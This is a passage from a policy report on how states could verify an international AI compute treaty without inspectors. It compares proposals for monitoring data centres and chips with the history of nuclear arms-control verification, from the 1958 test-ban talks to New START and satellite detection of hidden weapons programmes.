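# Verifying an AI treaty from outside: satellites, espionage and the visible traces of computing power

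## What an AI treaty would limit and the two ways to check it

Arms control agreements usually give each party some way to check on the others. Governments have developed such arrangements for missiles, nuclear material and chemical plants over several decades, and since about 2023 a small number of researchers have asked whether anything similar could work for an agreement limiting AI development. The answer depends largely on whether one state could find out, without anyone's permission, that another was breaking the limit. If so, a treaty might need little more than satellites and good analysts. Otherwise, the parties would have to let foreign inspectors near some of their most valuable computers or do without a verifiable treaty.

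Monitoring, verification and enforcement are easily confused. Monitoring means collecting observations, such as a satellite photograph of a new building with rows of cooling units on the roof. Verification means drawing a conclusion from those observations, for instance that the building is a data centre which the treaty required its owner to declare. Enforcement is what the other parties then do about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes verification from enforcement and cites nuclear practice as an example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, judges whether a state has complied but leaves penalties to governments, mostly by reporting to the UN Security Council.

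A correct judgement can still come too late. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want warning before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. Nuclear inspectors call this timely detection.

### From no consent to full consent

The ways of checking differ in how much the watched state has to agree to. Covert collection requires no agreement. It includes human sources, intercepted communications and break-ins to computer networks, all of which the target tries to stop. National technical means (NTM) is the treaty term for a state's own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and radars, which it uses without entering the other state's territory. These need no permission either, though the parties to several treaties since 1972 have promised not to interfere with them. Cooperative measures are agreed steps that make outside monitoring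 easier, such as exchanging data, giving notice of movements or leaving equipment in view. On-site inspection requires the host to admit foreign or international inspectors.

Nuclear treaties have used checks across nearly the whole range of intrusiveness. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) contrasts the very intrusive inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles with the sensor network for the nuclear test ban, which works entirely at a distance. For AI, the most intrusive proposal so far may be AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Under it, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's AI companies and could read staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

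Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by whose agreement each one needs:

- National technical means, which a state can use alone: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- Access-dependent methods, which need the suspected state's approval: inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers.
- Hardware-dependent methods, which need rules on how manufacturers design chips: tracking a chip's location, and automatic reports when someone uses it for a forbidden purpose.

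Their first group is wider than the traditional treaty term because it includes insiders who leak and electricity records that a state obtains through espionage, neither of which is a remote sensor. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, likewise puts "cyber" and "signals" capabilities under NTM. The difference matters because a promise not to interfere with satellites does not clearly protect a spy or a hacker. This report uses NTM in its narrower sense and counts espionage as covert collection.

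None of the authors discussed here would rely on outside monitoring alone to verify a treaty. Wasil and colleagues call the outside methods a valuable starting point but think they are weak against deliberate concealment and violations that happen in software. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence work as one of six layers of verification and treat satellite images as a supplement. They say a country could perhaps do the intelligence work unilaterally, but that its effectiveness is unclear. The AI Frontiers plan relies first on chipmakers' sales records, with satellite images and data on electricity use as an extra precaution.

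### Compute, and why proposals regulate it

Nearly all the proposals limit compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. It comes from AI chips, processors specialised for the large volume of simple arithmetic that these models require. Operators install the chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings with their own heavy power supply, cooling and networking. Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can often do both.

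A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is measured by the total number of FLOP it uses. The capacity of a cluster of chips is measured in FLOP per second, so it relates to the size of a run roughly as speed relates to distance. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. They calculate that 16 H100s, using faster 8-bit arithmetic and achieving half their theoretical speed, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day.

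The case for regulating compute is mostly practical. AI chips are physical and countable, few companies can make them, and frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need thousands. They are also expensive. In 2025, 16 H100s cost around $500,000, so 10,000 would have cost about $300 million. Baker and colleagues considered accounting for electricity or algorithms instead, but found that both have much broader uses. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so the number of operations serves as a proxy.

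Computing power becomes a less reliable proxy for capability as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a treaty that began by monitoring clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to monitor clusters of about 1,100 two years later to limit capabilities to the same level. This is why their draft also bans some research. The trend is also a serious problem for verification by satellite, since smaller clusters are presumably harder to detect.

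### What a treaty could limit

The draft by Scher and colleagues is a useful catalogue because it contains almost every kind of limit. Each party would have 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and would then keep a register of the chips. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to installation. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, apart from specific exemptions, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need prior approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. These limits are very strict, since according to the draft, between 50 and 100 existing models had already passed the upper threshold by mid-2025.

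Other proposals regulate the use of compute more than its amount. Baker and colleagues list possible rules, including regular tests of frontier models for dangerous abilities, a halt to deploying any model whose risks look unmanageable, and restrictions on frontier models built for military purposes.

A monitor would have to look for something different in each case.

| What the treaty limits | What the other side would have to observe |
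|---|---|
| Number of chips in a country | Factory output, sales, imports and smuggling, less the chips that fail or leave |
| Size of a facility | Its location, power supply and cooling, as clues to the chips inside |
| Training runs above a FLOP threshold | How many chips worked together, for how long, and whether they were training |
| New chip production | Advanced chip factories, their machines and their output |
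| Kinds of use | The models, data and code on the chips |

Factories and large data centres stay in place, so a state can photograph them repeatedly, but a training run happens inside a building that looks the same from outside before and after. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore separates three tasks: locating compute, checking that known compute is not running a large training job, and checking that the results of model tests are authentic. A state that has located a data centre still knows very little about whether it is running a large training job or whether reported test results are authentic.

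### An example agreement

A concrete case makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose two rival states sign an agreement with two rules:

1. Each must declare every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents.
2. Neither may train a model above an agreed FLOP threshold without declaring the training run.

An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy, describes a similar case in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and submit them to monitoring. It calls this a bargain for warning, in which both sides keep developing AI and each has some assurance that the other will not surprise it. Such an agreement is weaker than a cap but probably easier to sign.

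A state could cheat in two basic ways. It could secretly build a facility that the first rule obliges it to declare, or it could carry out an undeclared run in a known facility. Outside monitoring is much more likely to detect the hidden facility. The figure of 10,000 also reflects how easily hidden facilities can be found. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find them down to around 10,000. They call the prospects unclear at 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

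The agreement's chip threshold and FLOP threshold also have to be consistent with each other. On the assumptions above, a cluster just under the 10,000-chip threshold, which nobody has to declare, could perform roughly 8 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, about eight times what the most powerful models of 2024 took to train. So if the parties set the FLOP threshold well below 10²⁶, a state could exceed it on hardware it does not have to declare. At a threshold of 10²⁴, some 130 H100s would be enough to do so in three months, and the rival's satellites would have to find something the size of a modest server room. Scher and colleagues avoid the mismatch by setting the chip threshold at 16, where an illegal run would take impractically long, but outsiders have little hope of policing a threshold that low.

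The negotiators would also need to define a cluster. Chips in one building are easy to classify, but a state might link several smaller sites, or a company might rent capacity in a third country. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they share a location, have fast connections between them, or work together on the same job. The treaty would need a similar rule, or 20,000 chips spread across three towns would not have to be declared.

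### The political situation in December 2026

No treaty limits AI compute as of December 2026, and none is close. During the year, however, people inside the AI industry began asking for the tools that such a treaty would need. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and the chief scientist of its competitor OpenAI. Both companies responded favourably, as The Business Times reported in *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

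In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The last of the essay's three steps is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing is needed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Neither pacing nor the example agreement means a halt. In November, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said the United States should keep its chip export controls while it talks to China.

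The two governments have agreed to much less. At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. But Trump, citing the American lead, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The War on the Rocks article identifies the same obstacle to its own scheme, which is that a state that expects a lasting advantage from being ahead has little reason to join a system of mutual warning. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the summit's results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI, but neither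 side had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Researchers have got somewhat further than their governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out approaches to verification that the two countries might develop together. They say that finding arrangements both could accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. Panda expects the politics to be harder than the technical work, as it was with nuclear weapons, but still wants that work done now, before there is a treaty.

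## How states have monitored arms treaties without entering

The nuclear test ban talks were the first in which a treaty depended on how much one state could check from outside another's territory. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened the talks in Geneva in October 1958 and argued about inspectors for most of the next five years. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that relied entirely on outside monitoring.

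### Three inspections or seven

Scientists from both blocs had met in the summer of 1958 to work out what instruments could detect. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), they concluded that a network of 170 control posts would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But an underground explosion shakes the earth much as an earthquake does, and scientists could not always tell the two apart from distant readings, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some of the unexplained tremors.

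The Americans usually asked for 20 inspection visits a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet government offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and offered two or three again in December 1962. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. President Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not change his offer. He withdrew it on 15 July 1963, as the American negotiator's telegram in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting shows.

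The gap between seven visits and three looks small given what depended on it. If 20 visits covered a fifth of the unexplained tremors, there were about a hundred tremors a year. Inspectors choosing at random would have had a 7 per cent chance of reaching the site of a single secret test under the American number and 3 per cent under the Soviet one, and neither is much of a deterrent. Visits would have been useful mainly if seismologists could first pick out the most suspicious tremors, and then three might have done nearly as well as seven. Burr and Montford note that the Americans also worked for a time from incorrect data, which made tests look harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the 1958 scientists had thought.

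The dispute was only partly technical. Conservative senators in Washington wanted an ironclad system. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The treaty signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests only where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance, which meant in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It allowed them underground. The treaty sharply reduced radioactive fallout, but as Kimball and Boese (2003) recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, weapons development moved underground, where testing continued for another three decades. A compute treaty that covered only large, visible buildings could have a similar effect by giving developers a reason to move work into small ones.

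### What the parties promised in 1972

By the early 1970s both superpowers had photographic satellites. On 26 May 1972 they signed two agreements in Moscow. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), the other product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of launchers for the missiles themselves. Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement deal with verification in practically identical words:

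- Each party "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal" to check compliance.
- Each party undertakes "not to interfere with" the means that the other party uses for this purpose.
- Each party undertakes not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means.

In 1972 the Soviet Union agreed to let American satellites photograph its missile fields without interference, twelve years after it had shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a Soviet physicist, credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent for this kind of monitoring. Both the treaty and the Interim Agreement signed with it protect "national technical means" of verification, but neither defines the term or mentions satellites. The omission suited both governments because satellite reconnaissance was still secret, and neither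 had to reveal how much it could see.

The promise not to conceal did not require any change in "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so. The American delegation was uneasy about this, and six days before the signing it formally stressed that the article applied to the fitting out and berthing of submarines.

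The parties set up a Standing Consultative Commission where they could raise complaints about ambiguous situations and unintended interference. It had no power to rule on who was right.

### Spies and hackers

The clauses protect only technical means, and only when a state uses them in line with "generally recognized principles of international law". A satellite in orbit meets that condition, but an aircraft that crosses a border without permission does not. Neither text mentions human agents or covers intrusion into computer networks, which was hardly an issue in 1972. A state can therefore arrest an informer or lock a foreign hacker out of its servers without breaching the clauses, and it can hide documents from spies without violating the rule on concealment.

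Governments used espionage anyway. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) lists human sources, alongside satellites and intercepted signals, among the means the two sides used to monitor the later SALT II treaty. The agents worked at their own risk, and their findings were presumably harder to use, since a government could not present them to the commission without endangering the agents who supplied them.

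Some drafters would count "cyber" capabilities as national technical means (NTM) in an AI treaty. If the 1972 promise not to interfere with NTM covered these capabilities, each party would be promising not to keep the other's hackers out of its data centres. Governments seem very unlikely to agree to that, especially when the same intrusion could copy the models.

### Fitting the limits to the sensors

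Analysts could use satellite images of the period to count submarines in port and silos, the underground concrete tubes that hold intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators limited launchers. The *Interim Agreement* barred both sides from starting to build fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. It also limited the United States to 44 missile submarines and 710 submarine launch tubes, and the Soviet Union to 62 submarines and 950 tubes.

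The United States and the Soviet Union handled missile size similarly. The United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the two delegations could not agree on what counted as heavy. They did agree that neither side would enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent. Analysts can measure a silo's width from a photograph without knowing which missile it will hold.

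This approach had a weakness, because launchers were only a proxy for what worried both sides. The agreement did not stop either side from putting several warheads on each missile. Compute thresholds have the same weakness because they are only a proxy for capability.

SALT II, signed in 1979, had more detailed rules of the same sort. The parties could not put shelters over silos that would block the view of them. A submarine's launch tubes counted towards the total once the vessel began sea trials, when it was out in the open. If the treaty limited one version of a bomber but not another, the two had to differ visibly, to show which could perform the restricted mission.

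The parties also partly protected telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. Foreign listening posts collected these signals to work out, among other things, how heavy a load the missile could carry. SALT II allowed a country to encrypt its telemetry except where encryption impeded verification, which left the country testing the missile to judge what the other side needed. Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, an article from the mid-1980s, calls this restriction a "somewhat loose pledge" and explains that without readable telemetry, American analysts might be unable to tell a forbidden new missile from a permitted modification of an old one.

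The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but the United States and the Soviet Union observed it until 1986, when President Reagan abandoned it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists encrypted telemetry among the Soviet violations he cited.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The best-documented treaty violation detected by outside monitoring was a Soviet radar station in Siberia. Large radars that give early warning of incoming missiles look much like those that guide interceptors towards them. The ABM Treaty's negotiators wanted to allow early warning but prevent a nationwide defence, so Article VI(b) let each party build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar in that position can detect incoming missiles but is badly placed to direct a defence of the interior.

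The rule was also meant to give governments early warning. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memo to the US secretary of state, Nitze and Timbie recalled that large radars took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence. If analysts spotted one early, their government would have years to respond.

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a ten-storey building near Krasnoyarsk. It stood more than 465 miles from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across some 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. Construction had begun around 1979, so American intelligence had missed it for about four years. The Los Angeles Times attributed the delay to cloud and the long Arctic night. By 5 August, *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was citing recent satellite photographs as evidence that Moscow had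 broken the ABM Treaty.

The Soviet government replied that the station was for tracking objects in space. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* (1985) reports that the Reagan administration found the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and definitely one in February 1985. An internal Soviet note of December 1986 conceded that the radar faced the wrong way, but Moscow kept its public position. In 1987 it let visitors tour the site. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that in July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the station if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. That autumn it handed the building to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. An ambassador told the paper in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* that the dispute had by then become largely a matter of "face".

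The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally told his American counterpart in September 1989 that his country would take the radar down. On 23 October he told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). He also implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about it.

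The Americans recognised a probable breach within weeks of getting the photograph, but the Soviet Union took another six years and three months to admit it. That was longer than the radar had gone undetected, even counting from the first day of construction. The detection was still timely, because the Americans did not expect the station to operate before 1987 and the Soviet Union never finished it. But the radar was ten storeys tall and under construction for most of a decade. If analysts missed a faster project for four years, it would already be running when they found it.

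The photographs also did not reliably show what the radar was for. American officials thought it might direct a missile defence. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, gives a more practical explanation in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts. The military wanted an early-warning radar for that part of the country, but a lawful site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had a harsh climate and no infrastructure, and building inland was cheaper. If this is right, the Americans misjudged the motive but could still establish the violation, because the rule concerned where the radar stood and which way it faced. If the treaty had banned only radars meant for missile defence, Moscow might have kept to its cover story indefinitely.

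### Why the later treaties added inspectors

By the mid-1980s, weapons were becoming harder to monitor. New Soviet ICBMs travelled on vehicles, which made them harder to count than missiles in silos. Cruise missiles were small and easy to hide, and satellites could not distinguish a short-range conventional one from a long-range nuclear one. Outsiders also could not know how many interceptors a factory had built and stored. John Tower, the chief American negotiator on long-range weapons, said in 1985 that satellites and other spy systems were not enough and that verification would need "some intrusive forms".

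The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, introduced on-site inspections. Under the INF Treaty, monitoring equipment at missile factories included weight sensors and X-ray scanners. START added continuous monitoring of the production of mobile intercontinental ballistic missiles. It also settled the dispute over telemetry by requiring each side to hand over recordings of its test flights within 50 days, along with the information needed to interpret them. Satellites remained the basis of verification. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes national technical means, which include satellites, as the source of most of the information, with data exchanges, notifications and inspections adding to it.

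New START, in force from 2011, dropped the permanent monitors at factories and the cooperative measures that START had required, as the Heritage Foundation complained in *New START*. But it allowed 18 inspections a year, and inspectors could check the number of warheads on a deployed missile, which no satellite had done. They chose the missile, and the host exposed its front section with a cover over the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. The inspectors counted the bumps under the cover and compared the number with the host's declaration. These counts made it possible to limit each side's warheads, to 1,550, as well as its launchers.

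Inspectors could miss things too. After they announced a visit, the host had an hour before it had to lock down the base, and according to Morić and Korda that was often long enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers away. Inspections rarely uncovered an outright violation. Morić and Korda think a refusal to cooperate or explain is usually a better warning sign.

### After New START

Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump declined and asked for talks that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reported in mid-November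 that China was still reluctant. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders then met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

The satellites are still there, but the formal ban on interfering with NTM lapsed together with the limits. Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* had warned that this would happen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) warns that if an early-warning satellite fails or detects interference, analysts may now suspect the start of an attack.

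The last years of New START were also an unplanned test of monitoring without inspectors. In January 2025 the US State Department concluded "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection. That seems a little generous, because the finding covers only large-scale activity and, as far as anyone knows, Russia did not attempt a large violation. American analysts also knew what normal activity looked like from a decade of inspections and exchanged data, a baseline that an AI treaty would lack at the start. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, expects estimates to widen as the New START data ages, and commanders to ask for more weapons to be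 safe.

### Inspection by satellite

Morić works at Princeton and Korda at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that tracks nuclear arsenals. They propose replacing inspectors with what they call cooperative technical means, in which the host actively helps the other side's satellites to see. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

1. Both governments recommit to the New START limits and to non-interference, and resume exchanging data on the number, type and location of their weapons.
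2. The inspecting side picks a silo or submarine from the declared ones and names a time window.
3. The host opens the silo door, or the hatches of the submarine in port, while a satellite passes overhead. It may cover parts of the interior that the treaty does not concern.
4. To check warheads, the host removes the nose cover from a chosen missile and leaves the re-entry vehicles exposed for the satellite to photograph.
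5. Analysts compare what they see with the declaration, and look for inconsistencies over many such checks.

Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large painted codes. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would count the aircraft at a base, and optical satellites would read the codes when the weather cleared. At present analysts recognise a nuclear-capable American B-52 by a fin on each side of the fuselage, about 30 centimetres long, or a single pixel in the best ordinary commercial images.

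Resolution also limits what the scheme can verify on submarines. In one commercial photograph of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could see five bumps, which might have been loaded missiles or only protective water seals. Government satellite images are about three times sharper, but a host could still put an inflatable dummy in an empty silo. Morić and Korda suggest countermeasures such as lighting the interior or placing radar reflectors in empty silos. A host might also try to load missiles between satellite passes. Loading a large Russian ICBM takes about 12 hours, so the inspecting side would need images more often than that.

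No satellite can tell a real warhead from a decoy, so a count of re-entry vehicles gives only an upper limit on the number of warheads. Inspectors under New START faced some of the same limits. They mostly counted covered shapes, and they could use radiation detectors only to confirm a host's statement that an object was non-nuclear.

Stored warheads are harder to monitor. One proposal would close declared storage sites to undisclosed traffic and lay sand or metal chains across the access roads, so that radar satellites could detect whether a truck had passed. Inspectors would still visit sites that a country says are empty before satellites took over the monitoring, and the proposal acknowledges that a transfer of a few weapons could go unnoticed.

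They say in one place that the scheme could match the transparency of New START, and in another that it would at first be less likely than the older methods to detect cheating, though it might approach them with time. The second claim is easier to defend. The Council on Foreign Relations is even more sceptical and holds that the United States could not validate Russian compliance without on-site inspections.

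Much also depends on whether the host is willing to open the door each time. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, takes voluntary openness further by having a state prove its own compliance without any treaty, using open data and widely available monitoring tools. In either version, the host shows only what it has declared. An undeclared silo or storage site would never be selected, so the other side would have to find it with its own satellites.

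## Which weapons and plants could be seen from outside

How hard it is to find an undeclared site depends mostly on what it contains. A satellite analyst can count the silos in a missile field but would probably never find a cellar of spare warheads. Analysts call the trace by which an outsider recognises an activity its signature, which may be a shape on the ground, waste heat, an unusual gas or a purchase order. The signatures of weapons and the plants that make them will later serve as a comparison for those of data centres.

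### Launchers and stored warheads

Fixed launchers are the easiest to find. A silo takes months to dig, cannot be moved and looks distinctive in photographs. In 2021, researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find about 120 silos under construction in western China. Some Chinese commentators suggested the site was a wind farm, but later images ruled that out.

Mobile launchers are harder to count because they resemble other heavy trucks from above, and a crew can park one under a roof between satellite passes. The type of missile is even harder to identify. In the one serious case under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Russia had been developing a banned cruise missile for about five years before the United States accused it of testing the missile, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. American intelligence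 officials later explained that Russia had tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and at shorter range from a mobile one, so that neither test looked like a violation by itself. Baker tentatively rates the monitoring as adequate, because five years after the accusation Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles.

Stored warheads are almost undetectable from a distance. The fullest public assessment is *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It notes that the purpose-built bunkers nuclear powers use are distinctive in satellite photographs, but a cheating state would choose something like a warehouse on an industrial estate. Warheads emit neutrons and gamma rays, which detectors pick up only within about 100 metres, and shielding shortens that range. A house-sized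 building could hold hundreds of warheads, and an ordinary van could move them. The National Academies say the chance of finding such a store by national technical means (NTM) is probably low, and regard a leak by someone who knows about it as the surest way to locate it.

### Reactors and reprocessing plants

A state is easier to catch while it is making the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor, and a reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel to extract it. The National Academies estimate that a reactor making 80 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about ten bombs, has to release around 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and that infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. American analysts knew that North Korea had started its first plutonium reactor in 1986 because they saw steam rising from the cooling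 tower.

The National Academies therefore call hidden plutonium production "practically impossible". That seems too strong for small or unfinished reactors. By proportion, making one bomb's worth of plutonium a year needs only 25 megawatts. An unfinished reactor emits no heat, and an analyst may mistake the building site for a factory or a conventional power station. Small research reactors pose a different problem because they operate legally, so detecting their heat doesn't reveal a violation. Inspectors visit the smaller ones less often because these reactors would need more than a year to make enough plutonium for a bomb, but the National Academies point out in *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) that a state might want only one or two weapons.

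Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to filter out because it hardly reacts with anything. An IAEA study of 1999 estimated that samplers could detect a small plant more than 100 kilometres downwind in stable weather, and that 26 stations would cover the most likely parts of a million square kilometres of the Middle East. In *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials is less hopeful about fixed stations, because decades of reprocessing have left so much krypton-85 in the air that it quickly masks the release from a small hidden plant. The panel thinks that large-scale air sampling at random locations could still find significant reprocessing before a plant had separated enough plutonium for a bomb.

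Nobody has built such a network. The IAEA judged wide-area sampling too expensive, and some governments might not want neighbours analysing their plants' emissions. A careful operator could also freeze the krypton out of the exhaust. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (Kemp, 2016) concludes that because of such countermeasures, long-term verification will have to rely on other methods.

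### Enrichment plants

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share to around 90 per cent for a weapon. The early plants pushed uranium gas through miles of porous barriers. They were enormous, used huge amounts of electricity and were easy to spot. Plants that use gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, are smaller, use less electricity and are harder to spot.

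The National Academies calculate that a centrifuge plant making 250 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for about ten bombs, needs roughly 10,000 machines, 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of power. Many supermarkets and office blocks have similar floor space and power use. 10,000 H100 chips, each rated at up to 700 watts, would draw up to 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is more than twenty times as much as the centrifuge plant.

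Air sampling is of little use for detecting enrichment, because the traces are nearly absent ten kilometres away. A plant a tenth of that size might release between a hundredth of a gram and one gram of enriched uranium in a year. Even at one gram, the 26 stations that would be enough to detect reprocessing could cover only a tiny fraction of the same territory. The traces are excellent evidence at a distance of one metre, inside or beside a suspect building. An inspector can wipe a wall with filter paper, and a laboratory can tell from a few particles whether anyone has enriched uranium there and to what level.

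Outsiders can also look for the plant's uranium supply. Enriching enough uranium for ten bombs takes 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium, and satellites can easily identify mines and mills. A state that wants to hide enrichment therefore has to hide its mining and milling too, or import uranium and risk someone intercepting its correspondence with suppliers.

### Chemical and biological plants

A factory for nerve agents resembles one for pesticides or medicines, with similar vessels and often the same ingredients. Satellite images may show fences, guards and heavy ventilation, but none of these is conclusive. In 1988 the United States accused Libya of building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Libya said the plant made medicines, and admitted only in 2004 that it had produced mustard gas there. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Sudan, partly because a soil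 sample from nearby reportedly contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Al-Shifa did make medicines, and American officials never gave convincing public proof that it made anything else. Both governments had offered the same innocent explanation, and outside evidence did not reliably distinguish Libya's, which was false, from Sudan's, which was probably true.

Biological weapons plants are even harder to detect from outside. The same fermenters can be used to grow anthrax or make vaccines. Because microbes multiply, a programme can start from a vial and needs no traceable supply of raw material. A few rooms could be enough to produce a dangerous quantity. These plants emit nothing comparable to reactor heat or krypton-85 that a satellite or air sampler could detect.

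### How five hidden programmes came to light

The known cases show how these signatures worked in practice. The times below are rough because governments dispute several starting dates and intelligence agencies often knew of a site long before they announced it.

| Programme | Work began | Discovery | Time taken | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 1973 | October 1989 | About 16 years | A defector |
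| Iraqi uranium enrichment | About 1982 | Mid-1991 | About 9 years | A defector, then inspectors |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | About 2000–01 | Public in August 2002 | 1 to 2 years | Disputed: an opposition group or an earlier intelligence tip |
| Syrian reactor at al Kibar | About 2001 | Building found 2005–06, purpose established spring 2007 | 4 to 5 years, then 6 | Photographs taken on the ground |
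| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | Before March 2007, or 2008 by Iran's account | Public in September 2009 | At least 2½ years, or about 1 | Several kinds of intelligence, including satellite images |

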